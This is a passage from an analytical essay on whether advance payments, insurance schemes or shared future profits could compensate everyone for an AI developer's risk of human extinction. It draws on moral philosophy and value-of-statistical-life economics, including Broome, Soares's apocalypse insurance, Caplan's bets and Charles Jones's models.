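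Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, calculates how large a bequest might have to be to compensate for death. He imagines a man who spends $25,000 on himself and cares a good deal about his heirs. The man's choices about small risks imply that his life is worth $5 million to him, but he would need another $67.5 million in his estate to be indifferent between living and dying. That sum is finite, as Jones-Lee's argument suggests, but it is more than 13 times the value implied by the small risks. In Feldman's formula, it grows without limit as the man's concern for his heirs falls towards zero.

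Extinction makes this reply almost useless, because the heirs die too. Broome ruled out bequests to keep his example simple. Critics could fairly call that assumption unrealistic for a tunnel or a power station, but it is true in the case of extinction.

Linnerooth takes a middle position. She thinks economists can legitimately price small risks in advance but should stop when the danger to each person becomes serious. Money is worth less to people the less likely they are to live to spend it, so the payments they demand exaggerate how bad large risks are compared with small ones. By her standard, a 1-in-1,000 risk is probably small enough to price, since the payment in the model is only about 0.1% higher than one strictly proportional to the risk. However, she expressly excluded catastrophes that affect many people at once from her discussion.

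Hammitt and Treich explain why information changes the result even though it doesn't change how many people will die. Suppose two people have $100 each, and a project would benefit each of them by $12 but add an average 10% risk of death. If neither knows who is in more danger, each needs $11.11 to accept the risk, and the project passes. If they learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other none, the endangered person needs $25, which is more than the project's total benefit of $24, so it fails. Their average expected welfare is the same in both cases and is higher than it would be without the project. Hammitt and Treich conclude that adding up payments is different from adding up welfare, because a dollar is worth less to someone who is more likely to die.

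This explains the inconsistency but doesn't show that the dead receive compensation. *Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* (2012) agrees with Broome on this question. It holds that cost-benefit analysis requires that the winners be able to compensate the losers, and that economists fail to meet this requirement when they substitute the risk of death for the death itself.

Broome's later work puts less weight on victims' ignorance. In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) argues that a risk is bad only because of what it is a risk of, so a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing one's life is a ten-thousandth as bad as losing it. Payments for risks don't follow this proportion, and he now calls for abandoning the practice of adding them up. He grants that what people demand for a risk gives useful information about the value they put on their lives, whereas in 1978 he called ex ante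 valuations of death worthless. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) rejects the common claim that economists can price risks to life without pricing lives. On this account, a payment for a risk is always a payment towards a possible death.

### When the risk is shared

Broome's 1978 argument relies on the government knowing that someone will die. If each of 8 billion people faces an independent 1-in-1,000 risk, the company knows this too, because the chance that nobody dies is 1 divided by a number with about 3.5 million digits. Some 8 million people will accept a small sum and then die, and everything Broome says about the patients at the treatment centre applies to them.

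If the risk is shared, the company can't know that there will be any victims, because there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies and everyone keeps the money. Broome says that when a government accepts a deadly project by pricing the risk, it knows it would reject the project if it looked again later. A company that looked again at the shared-risk project would most likely find that it had harmed no one.

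His cases have to change accordingly. No one can learn the victims' names tomorrow, because the uncertainty is about whether the project will kill everyone, and it is much more likely to be safe than lethal. The sealed box would contain a single word, "safe" or "lethal". Leaving it shut would be at least as wrong as before, since all 8 billion people would refuse the payment if the word were "lethal". A company that could learn more by further testing therefore can't use the payment as a reason to skip the tests. The case where officials hide the results hardly changes. If the company has found that the risk is 1 in 10, it exploits people's ignorance by paying them for a risk of 1 in 1,000.

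The comparison between one known victim and a thousand unknown ones is somewhat less persuasive here. Mishan's method assigns an infinite cost to a project that is certain to kill one named person, but a finite cost to the shared-risk project, whose expected death toll is 8 million. That ranking still looks wrong, but a defender of the shared-risk project can reply that it would probably kill nobody, which wasn't true when a thousand people were certain to die.

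Risks too small for people to notice become more worrying when everyone shares them. A one-in-ten-million risk of human extinction has an expected toll of 800 deaths, but the company imposing it might not have to pay anything, because nobody would ask for compensation. If companies carried out a million such projects one after another, the chance of one causing extinction would be almost 10%.

The remaining objection concerns a possible outcome rather than a certain one. The company can't promise that its payments will leave nobody worse off. It can say only that there will probably be no victims, and the payments don't make that more likely. There will be deaths to compensate for only if the project is unsafe, and the company knows in advance that everyone it paid would then lose far more than they received.

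A supporter of Broome might answer that the cost is infinite anyway, since one thousandth of an infinite loss is still infinite, but this reasoning also gives every car journey an infinite cost. Broome's comparison with roses suggests that the infinity comes from measuring a death in money. His later method, which multiplies the badness of each death by its probability, avoids this problem and counts the independent and shared risks as equally bad for the people now alive. In his 2022 lecture he adds that a calculation based on people's well-being may not capture all the badness of extinction, because the species might have a value of its own.

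### Complaints about prospects and complaints about outcomes

Some philosophers would say that the company must justify the project to each person, and that compensation is only one way to do so. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. They disagree about how to weigh objections to risk. On the ex ante version, a person's objection depends on how the act changes her prospects.

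Johann Frick defends this version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of death for each child but otherwise leave the child unharmed. If the risks are independent, about a thousand children will die. Frick thinks giving the riskier vaccine is still permissible, because someone choosing for any one of the children, with only that child's good in mind, could reasonably choose it.

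In the test case, a payment that people would gladly accept for the risk improves everyone's prospects, as the better chance of full health does in Frick's case. On this view, then, nobody has a complaint about being worse off ex ante, whether the risk is independent or shared. Frick does not treat this kind of justification as the whole of morality, and his view allows other reasons against a project that might end humanity.

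Ex ante justification seems to allow the sealed-box trick, since each patient's prospects may look good until someone opens the box. Frick restricts it for such cases. If a plan requires the agent to act again later, the agent must be able to justify that later act with the information available then. A government that has to refuse treatment tomorrow to patients it can then identify would not meet this requirement. An AI company that learned halfway through that its system was lethal could not justify continuing by citing what everyone had accepted at the start.

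Ex post contractualists look at how badly each person may end up. Sophia Reibetanz argued in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that if we know somebody will suffer a certain harm, we should count that person's complaint at full strength, even if we can't say who it is. On this view, 8 million people killed by independent risks would have very strong complaints against a project that brings the others modest benefits. But a shared risk may harm no one, so there is no certain victim whose complaint can count in full. If an ex post contractualist discounts the complaints by the 1-in-1,000 chance that they arise, the shared risk may be easier to justify than the independent ones.

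In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013), Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve criticise the ex ante Pareto principle, which favours an option whenever it improves everyone's prospects. They argue instead that if a decision-maker knows she would make the same choice whatever the missing facts turned out to be, she should make that choice now. Suppose a company would reject the independent-risk project if it knew the names of the 8 million people who will die. It would do so for almost any list of names, so it doesn't need to see the list before refusing. This gives a general reason for the answer Broome wanted about the box.

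A decision-maker with full information would go ahead with the shared-risk project in 999 cases out of 1,000 and stop it in the other. Because the choice isn't the same in every case, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle doesn't settle whether to go ahead, and their argument against relying on people's prospects doesn't apply. Fleurbaey had proposed in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010) that decision-makers should respect individuals' preferences about risk when everyone would be equally well off in each possible outcome. The shared-risk project comes close to meeting this condition, although a newborn loses more by dying than a man of ninety does.

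Much of the philosophical case against ex ante justification thus depends on the project sacrificing some people to benefit others. Extinction would leave no one alive to benefit, so a company could argue that it treats everyone alike. That is a defence against the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't make the payment any larger compared with what people would lose.

### Money that arrives years before the event

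Broome's victim dies immediately, so he can't enjoy any payment. In the test case, the company might pay everyone ten years before it starts the project. People could work less, live in better homes or pay for medical treatment, and extinction would not undo the good years they had already lived.

Suppose the years after the project begins are worth 100 to a woman, and the payment adds g to her life before then. A risk q of extinction reduces the expected value of her later years by 100q. She is no worse off ex ante if g is at least 100q, or 0.1 when q is 1 in 1,000. The table shows how her life compares if she receives exactly that much. It leaves out the ordinary value of the ten years before the project, which is the same in every row.

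| What happens | Value from the payment | Value of her later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project and no payment | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Payment, and the project is safe | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 |
| Payment, and the project kills everyone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Extinction without any payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her expected total with the project is 100, so the payment fully makes up for the change in her prospects. If the project kills her, the payment still leaves her 0.1 better off than extinction alone would have. In the earlier notation, P is greater than H, and she has received partial compensation. The missing-recipient argument depends on the false assumption that a payment made before a harm can't compensate for it.

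But the payment covers only a tiny fraction of the loss. A payment that only just makes a risk worth bearing is worth the probability of death multiplied by the loss, so for a 1-in-1,000 risk, it covers a thousandth of what the victim loses by dying. A smaller risk lowers the payment and leaves anyone who dies with less compensation. If the company held the money in trust until people had survived, those who died would receive nothing.

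Spending the money first also shows that Broome's infinite price depends partly on his assumption of immediate death. If the payment could add 100 to the woman's life before the project started, it would fully compensate her even for certain death. Money can probably do this for someone who had only a few weeks left anyway. The next section covers whether any sum could do it for a healthy thirty-year-old.

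Delay also creates new problems. Some people who accept the money will die of other causes before the project starts, and they lose nothing by accepting it. More than a billion children will be born in the ten years after the payment. They will get nothing unless their parents spend some of the money on them or the company pays them separately, even though they would have as much to lose as anyone.

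### Whether bearing a risk is already a harm

One objection to counting the early payment as partial compensation for death is that the company paid it for bearing the risk, which is why survivors keep it too. If the woman in the example dies, she has received everything she was due for the risk and nothing for her death. This objection is right only if bearing the risk and dying from it are separate losses.

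Claire Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) argues that exposing someone to a risk makes her worse off even if nothing comes of it, because people prefer to be safe and their safety is part of their welfare. On this view, the company harms all 8 billion people when it starts the project, and the payment may fully compensate every one of them for that harm. If the project then kills them, their deaths are a separate and much greater harm.

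Stephen Perry argues in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) that a risk is not in itself a harm. A probability may describe what someone knows, but it is hard to see how one person's uncertainty could damage another's interests. Or it may describe how often something happens in a class of similar cases, which leaves open what will happen to any particular person. This fits Broome's description of probability as a sort of ignorance. Perhaps the AI system the company has built is already certain either to kill everyone or to kill no one, and people say "1 in 1,000" only because they don't know which. If the system is safe, Perry's view implies that the payment was a windfall for people who suffered no harm. If it is lethal, the deaths are the only harm, and the payment can count as a small advance on compensation for them.

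John Oberdiek takes a different view in *Imposing Risk* (2017), where he compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if a walker never steps on the trap, she can no longer safely take that route, which limits her autonomy. A shared risk of extinction is an extreme case because nobody can move out of range of a project that would kill everyone, whereas someone who lives near a dangerous factory can at least move away. Money may give people new options to replace those they have lost, but it can't give them a safe one unless they can also stop the project.

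All three can agree that living under the threat may do ordinary harm. Some people would be frightened for years, and others might give up plans to have children or train for a profession. Money could help them as it helps people whose lives have been disrupted by an accident, and they would be alive to use it.

If, as Broome now argues, a risk is bad only because of the death it may lead to, it makes sense to count the payment towards the death. The company then owes nothing separate for the probability of death itself, and if the person dies, the payment makes up for a thousandth of the loss. Someone who follows Finkelstein will say that the payment covers the risk fully and the death not at all. The two views differ little in practice, because on both of them an advance payment can compensate people for bearing the risk in the test case, but those who die bear nearly all of the loss.

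The company's best answer is that miners and test pilots also take extra pay for dangerous work, and if one of them dies, few people think the bargain was a fraud because the pay didn't match the value of his life. By accepting the pay, he may have given up his claim to more. This defense relies on consent, so it works only for people who could have avoided the risk by refusing the offer. A miner can look for another job, but a woman who refuses the company's money would still die if the project went wrong.

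## How large a payment in advance would have to be

### Apocalypse insurance

People who might cause more damage than they could pay for can buy liability insurance. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of doing damage worth ten times what they own, each can put a tenth of their wealth into a common pool, which will cover the one accident they should expect. This arrangement does not work for extinction. An insurer would charge an AI developer almost nothing for cover against killing everyone, because nobody would ever make a claim.

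Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, therefore proposed a different kind of cover called "apocalypse insurance". A developer would immediately pay every person it endangers for the chance that it will kill them. More dangerous projects would cost more, so a reckless developer could not afford to continue. Soares compares this to the tiny risk that aircraft pose to the people they fly over. If an airline earns more from a route than those people would accept as payment for the risk, it could pay them and everyone would gain. He regards imposing the risk without paying as a form of theft.

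Critics replied that a payment made before the loss, whether or not the loss ever happens, is closer to buying permission than to insurance. They also worried about who would set the price. A court that awards damages can examine a harm that has happened, but an official who bills companies for harms that might happen could use the same power against any activity he disliked. Soares doesn't offer a worked-out policy and doubts that governments could run one. He supports a state-enforced halt to advanced AI development. He argues that even someone who wants very little government can object when a company risks other people's lives without paying them.

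### A bet that pays first

Two people have already used a contract of this kind. In January 2017, Caplan (2017), an economist who thinks fears of AI extinction are fanciful, announced that he had paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to end the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if that hasn't happened by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky was paid first because he couldn't collect after the world ended. *Betting on bad futures* traces the idea to a 2012 suggestion by another economist, Garett Jones.

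Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, which cover most of what could go wrong. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", and if he dies in the meantime, his heirs can claim the money. The contract therefore needs a court or a third party only if humans survive, in which case courts still exist.

The bet is weaker evidence of either man's beliefs than it seems. Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would grow to $200 by 2030 anyway. Yudkowsky would have done better with a cheaper bank loan, which he also wouldn't have to repay after extinction. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet with steeper terms. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same deadline, less than four years away,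 which amounts to at least 19% interest a year. Caplan adds that he has never met anyone who expects doom and says they are borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left.

Apocalypse insurance differs from these bets because the recipients keep the money if humanity survives. A developer could copy the bets more closely by lending everyone money and collecting it ten years later, after its project had proved safe. Only the victims would benefit, because they would never have to repay the loan. But with a 999-in-1,000 chance of having to repay, few people would want to borrow much, and the developer would have to trust them not to spend it all. Another difference is that Caplan and Yudkowsky both agreed to their bet, and neither was creating the danger.

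### The bill for a 1-in-1,000 risk

Economists price a small risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is the payment people require to accept the risk divided by the size of the risk. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their chance of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death.

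The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, each American would need $14,200 to accept the 1-in-1,000 risk in the test case, or $4.8 trillion in total for about 340 million people. The US health department uses a similar central value of $14.1 million, but *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, which would put the total between $2.2 trillion and $7.3 trillion. Kearsley's values are based on what people would pay for more safety. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the payment needed may be higher.

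A world estimate has to allow for incomes lower than America's. Kearsley assumes that as Americans grow richer, the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to their income. Assuming that the same proportion holds between countries is much bolder, but if it does, everyone needs about a sixth of a year's income. This is because the American figure of $14,200 is about a sixth of the country's annual output per person of $85,000. The world produces roughly $115 trillion a year, so the total would be about $19 trillion.

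| Who receives what | Average per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only, at the health department's low value | $6,600 | $2.2 trillion |
| Americans only, at the transport department's value | $14,200 | $4.8 trillion |
| Everyone on Earth, in proportion to income | $2,400 | $19 trillion |
| Everyone on Earth, at the American rate | $14,200 | $114 trillion |

A developer with revenue of $100 billion a year, a generous figure for a company that only builds AI, would need about 190 years of revenue to pay the $19 trillion. If it could reduce the risk to one in a million, it would owe $19 billion, or a few months' revenue. Soares would presumably count this as a success, since the company would have a very strong reason to make its system safer.

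One of his critics used a lower valuation of the world, twenty years of its output, and deliberately left out the value of the lives themselves. On that basis, the test case would cost $2.3 trillion, which is still 23 years of the same company's revenue.

### What it is worth spending to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the same kind of arithmetic. He starts from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up about 4% of a year's output. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US produces per person in a year.

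How much of that to spend depends on whether the spending works. Let s be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. In Jones's model the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where δ is the risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of ordinary consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 1% for δ, 180 for v and 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is a little under 2%.

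Jones's main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction in about ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a sum equal to one year's output would remove half of that part. Under these assumptions, it is worth spending 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the average result was 8.1% of output. About a third of the runs gave zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures gives any weight to future generations.

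Jones finds that if the risk is 0.1%, as in the test case, and his other main assumptions stay the same, society should spend nothing on reducing it. People would still want about a sixth of a year's income to bear it. Spending on safety makes sense only if it reduces the risk enough, but people in danger have the same claim to payment whether or not anyone knows how to reduce the danger. Jones's percentages therefore don't measure how much a developer would owe, although effective spending on safety would reduce that amount.

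### When no sum is enough

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk works only when the risk is small. The simple model in the previous section assumes that every extra dollar is equally useful, so the payment a person needs becomes infinite only when death is certain. If each extra dollar is less useful than the last, the payment can become infinite at a much lower risk.

Jones's figures imply a limit on the risk that a payment in advance can make up for. Suppose a woman spends $56,000 a year, has forty years to live, and values her remaining life at 180 times her annual spending, or about $10 million. Each year of life is then worth 4.5 years of spending to her. If the project starts in ten years, she has thirty years at stake, worth 135 years of spending, so a risk q of extinction is an expected loss of 135q. In Jones's well-being function, spending c times as much for a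 year adds 1 − 1/c in the same units, which is less than 1 however large c is. Ten years of unlimited spending would therefore add less than 10. No payment that she has to use before the project starts can make up for a risk above 10/135, or about 7.4%.

Economists also often use a logarithmic function, in which the yearly gain is ln c and has no upper limit. The table compares the two functions without discounting later years.

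| Risk of extinction | Extra spending needed each year, Jones's function | Extra spending needed each year, logarithmic function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $770 | $760 |
| 1% | $8,700 | $8,100 |
| 5% | $116,000 | $54,000 |
| 7% | $962,000 | $88,000 |
| 10% | No sum is enough | $160,000 |
| 25% | No sum is enough | $1.6 million |

The choice of function makes little difference in the test case, but it matters a great deal if the risk is as high as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% or Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. Under Jones's function, the developer could not pay enough in advance at any of those levels. Under the other function, a 10% risk would require nearly quadrupling everyone's spending for ten years. The world could not produce that many goods, so printing the money would only raise prices.

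A scheme in this position would fail to find a price, and Soares can say that this is the right result, because a developer shouldn't go ahead with a project so dangerous that people wouldn't accept any payment for it. A developer might answer that it can offer more than present-day money, such as shares in the wealth AI will create. In slides by Jones (2025), people whose well-being follows the logarithmic function would take a 33% risk of extinction in return for much faster growth, while more cautious people would accept at most 2%. But they would have to survive to enjoy that growth, and the next section considers whether it can count as compensation.

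### Different prices for rich and poor

*Life and Death Choices*, a chapter in a textbook on welfare economics, has a model in which a person with $25,000 to spend wants $10,000 to accept an extra 1% risk of death. The value of a life in the model rises with the square root of what a person has to spend, so someone with $100,000 would want $20,000. The richer person wants more because a dollar does less for them and they have at least as much to lose by dying.

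The payments differ more under the proportional rule used for the world estimate. For the same risk of death, an American on the average income gets $14,200, a farmer who lives on $2,000 a year gets $334, and someone with an income of $5 million gets $835,000. If the value of a statistical life rose faster than income, in proportion to its 1.5th power, the farmer would get only about $51.

In a real scheme, this would give the richest tenth of humanity roughly half of the payments, because they receive roughly half of all income. Few governments would be likely to agree to this, and the farmer would probably not feel that the developer had treated her as an equal.

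An economist would defend the sums as measures of what people would accept, not of what their lives are worth. If $334 is enough for the farmer, she is no worse off, judged before the outcome is known, and paying the millionaire the same amount would leave him worse off. A flat payment of $14,200 to everyone avoids the insult and would be very good for the farmer, but it would cost $114 trillion and still be too little for anyone rich. To pay everyone equally and also compensate each of them for the risk, the developer would have to pay everyone what the richest person demands.

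### A single refusal

Soares imagines a trade that leaves everyone better off, so everyone must be willing to make it. One critic said he would take a 16% risk of death for $1 million, but if he already had $50 million, he wouldn't take it for any amount of money. A single person with that much money and the same view could block the project. Others would refuse because they think it wrong to accept money for such a risk. If only one person in a million refused, 8,000 people would refuse.

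Some people would refuse only to get a larger payment. Once everyone else had signed, the last person could hold out for nearly all the profit. Everyone would therefore like to be last, and the developer might never finish collecting signatures. About two billion people are under fifteen, so their parents would have to decide for them and might be tempted to spend the money on something other than their children.

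Defenders of a payment scheme can drop the requirement that everyone agree and let an official set a fair price, much as governments do when they need land for a road and an owner won't sell. They can also question whether the refusals are sincere. Americans run about a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying on the roads every eight or nine years, mostly for convenience. Someone who drives to the shops but says no sum would compensate for a 1-in-1,000 risk may not have thought about the numbers.

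Someone who accepts the risk of driving to the shops may still object to a company imposing the same risk on her, because she chose to drive and she gets the shopping. If an official sets the price and she thinks it too low, the scheme takes something from her that she didn't agree to sell. A landowner forced to sell at an official price is at least still alive and can buy another house.

### What people tell pollsters

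A survey of 933 Australians gives some idea of how people would start such a negotiation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of them expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year and carries a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight. Experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, which *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The test case is worse still, with 8 million expected deaths, equal to more than 50,000 years of deaths in commercial aviation.

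These answers describe a safety standard rather than a price. People will ask for very safe AI when they give up nothing for it, and some of the 94% might accept much less safety in return for money. They also may not act on what they say about extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Someone who thought extinction likely and priced it with the table above would refuse every offer. Most of these voters apparently consider other issues more important, so it is hard to tell from a poll what payment they would accept.

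### Whose probability sets the price

The size of the payment depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, who thinks it is effectively zero. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Among the 1,321 who answered one version of a question about human extinction from AI, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so these estimates can't be used directly as a chance of death. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on nearly the same question, but the respondents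 were attending a talk on the subject at Harvard and so weren't a random sample.

Even if the payment rose only in proportion to the risk, an American would be due $14,200 at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and $710,000 at 5%. The developer would therefore gain by arguing for the lower number, and the public by claiming to be very afraid. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but anyone calculating the payment would have to treat that figure as a measurement.

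Soares suggests that real-money prediction markets could supply the probability. They would face the same difficulty as the Caplan bet, because nobody can collect after extinction. If the pessimists receive their money first, the market price partly reflects interest rates and how much the optimists trust the pessimists to repay. Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because people could easily accuse a rival of posing such a risk, and the rival would find it very hard to disprove. The critic who valued the world at twenty years of output calculated that, with payment spread over 77 years, anyone with a 1-in-25-million chance of destroying it would owe about $1 million a year.

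The economist and politician Andrew Leigh accepts that extinction risks involve Knightian uncertainty, which means that people can't reliably estimate the odds. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), he argues that giving up cost-benefit analysis would still leave governments without a disciplined way to weigh the loss. This is a good reason to calculate with several probabilities before deciding what to do. But a payment scheme has to choose one, and if it chooses 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 20, everyone receives about a fiftieth of what they should, or less.

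### A price borrowed from smaller risks

The official values are based on risks that differ from extinction in kind as well as size. In the EPA's example, one of 100,000 people dies and the others survive. A worker may accept less pay for a dangerous job because he expects that, if he dies, his children will still grow up and someone else will finish the building. Extinction would remove these reasons, along with the bequests discussed in the previous section.

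The effect would be clearest for parents. A mother might accept $14,200 for a risk to herself but want far more if her two children must share the risk. The developer can pay each child $14,200 too, but that covers the children's own losses, not what their deaths would mean to her. Some of the bias may be in the opposite direction, because she wouldn't have to live without her children, as parents usually must when a child dies, and that is part of what makes a child's death so terrible.

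Economists could try to measure this by asking people directly about shared risks, or they could add an amount for what people care about beyond their own lives. Jones takes the second approach in one version of his model by valuing the welfare of a future generation as large as the present one. This triples the value at stake and raises the best level of spending on safety from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. Tripling the value in the test case would raise each American's payment to $42,600.

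Any such adjustment would be open to dispute, as the ordinary values already are. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* describes a new challenge to the broad consensus on valuing risks of death that has guided American agencies for decades. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance on the subject, effective in February 2026, less than two years after issuing it, partly because it seemed to inflate the benefits of regulation. In the test case, each $1 million change in the American value of a statistical life would change the worldwide bill by about $1.4 trillion, so developers would have a strong incentive to hire economists to argue for a lower value.

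## Counting benefits that arrive only if humanity survives

When AI developers explain why a dangerous project could still be good for everyone, they point to the wealth, cures and longer lives that would follow if it went well, and seldom offer cash. These are survival-contingent benefits, which people receive only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. A developer can easily promise them even if it could never afford to pay everyone in advance.

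Suppose the company in the test case pledges everyone a share of its later profits. The share would be worth 50 to a woman whose remaining life is otherwise worth 100.

| | Humanity survives (999 in 1,000) | Extinction (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Project without the pledge | 100 | 0 |
| Project with the pledge | 150 | 0 |

The pledge changes only the first column. If the project kills her, P equals H, and would even if the pledge were a thousand times larger, so the pledge does not compensate her for her death at all. Even the tiny advance payment in the earlier example left her 0.1 better off than extinction alone would have.

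She could try to get the benefit early by selling her share to an investor. But he would have to cut his own spending to pay her, and he would die too if the project caused extinction. The sale moves existing goods from one possible victim to another, so humanity as a whole still can't spend future profits that may never arrive.

### What developers have promised

The best-known plan for such a pledge is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2020 report of the same name. An AI company that signs it promises to donate a large share of its profits if they ever grow so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The report presents the clause as a way to spread the gains from AI and help people who lose their jobs, not as repayment for a risk of death. A company that caused extinction while pursuing such a breakthrough would owe nothing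 under the clause.

OpenAI made a more definite commitment when it restructured in October 2025. The foundation that controls the company received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the dangers of AI. Some of this money can help people before any catastrophe. A patient cured next year, for example, would still have had the extra years she lived before it. The extra shares are a clearer example of a benefit that arrives only if humanity survives. OpenAI, too, described the arrangement as sharing the benefits of AI, not as payment for danger. As payment it would be small, since $130 billion is less than 1% of the $19 trillion bill for the test case.

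Soares would let developers pay part of their apocalypse insurance out of the value their technology creates. One of his critics called this a loophole. A company that had planned to keep 10% of the universe could offer to keep 9% instead, and on paper the extra 1% would cover almost any premium, even though nothing would change for the people in danger. The critic also saw a problem with disallowing such offers, because the premium might then block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia.

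### A gamble whose losers get nothing

The case of the utopia suggests a reply on the developer's behalf. People often take gambles that pay nothing if they lose, and some of those gambles are sensible. If q is the risk of extinction and b is what the project adds to a life worth 100, the woman's prospects improve when

(1 − q)(100 + b) > 100

In the test case, b only has to be slightly more than 0.1. If every day counts equally, someone with forty years left would need the project to add about fifteen days to her life. At a 10% risk she would need another 4.4 years, and at 25% another 13.3 years.

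According to this reply, a large enough prize in the first column makes up for the zeros in the second when people judge the project ex ante. Whether any prize is large enough depends on the size of the risk and on whether the project makes people richer or lets them live longer.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster economic growth could justify. He measures how good a year is for someone who consumes an amount c with the function

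u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or ū + ln c when γ equals 1. Being dead counts as zero. The number γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū ensures that life is better than death. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times what an average American now consumes in a year. The figures in the previous section implied 4.5 times, because they assumed higher consumption.

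If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, the function is ū − 1/c, and ū has to be 7 for a year today to be worth 6. As people get richer, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so no year can be worth more than 7. Economists call such a function bounded. Unlimited wealth would make each year only a sixth better than today. A gamble on unlimited wealth, with a risk δ of extinction, would therefore be better than keeping today's standard of living for ever only if 7(1 − δ) is greater than 6, which requires a risk below one in seven, or about 14%.

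Jones's own limit is half as high, at 7.1%, because he assumes consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. At his discount rate, that growth alone would provide half of what unlimited wealth could add.

The next table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking in Jones's model. Without AI, life expectancy is 100 years. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200.

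| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with longer lives | Unlimited wealth at once | The same, with longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, the function has no ceiling, and unlimited wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. In the lower two rows, wealth justifies very little risk, and going from fast growth to infinite wealth adds only a point or two. Longer lives have a much larger effect because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. A person who already has nearly everything money can buy gains little from more money, but a second century of that life is worth about as much as the first, apart from discounting.

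Jones also considers a society that can decide how long to run a dangerous AI system. Each year of use brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the society should stop when the ratio reaches ten. With γ at 2, that happens after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. With the logarithmic function it takes forty years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk has reached one in three. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the society shouldn't start, because the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption.

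The risk in the test case, 0.1%, is below every limit in the table. If the project brought everyone growth of that kind, it would improve the prospects of even the most cautious people Jones considers. At Amodei's range of 10% to 25%, with γ at 2 or 3, no amount of wealth would justify the gamble, but medical advances that halved the death rate would.

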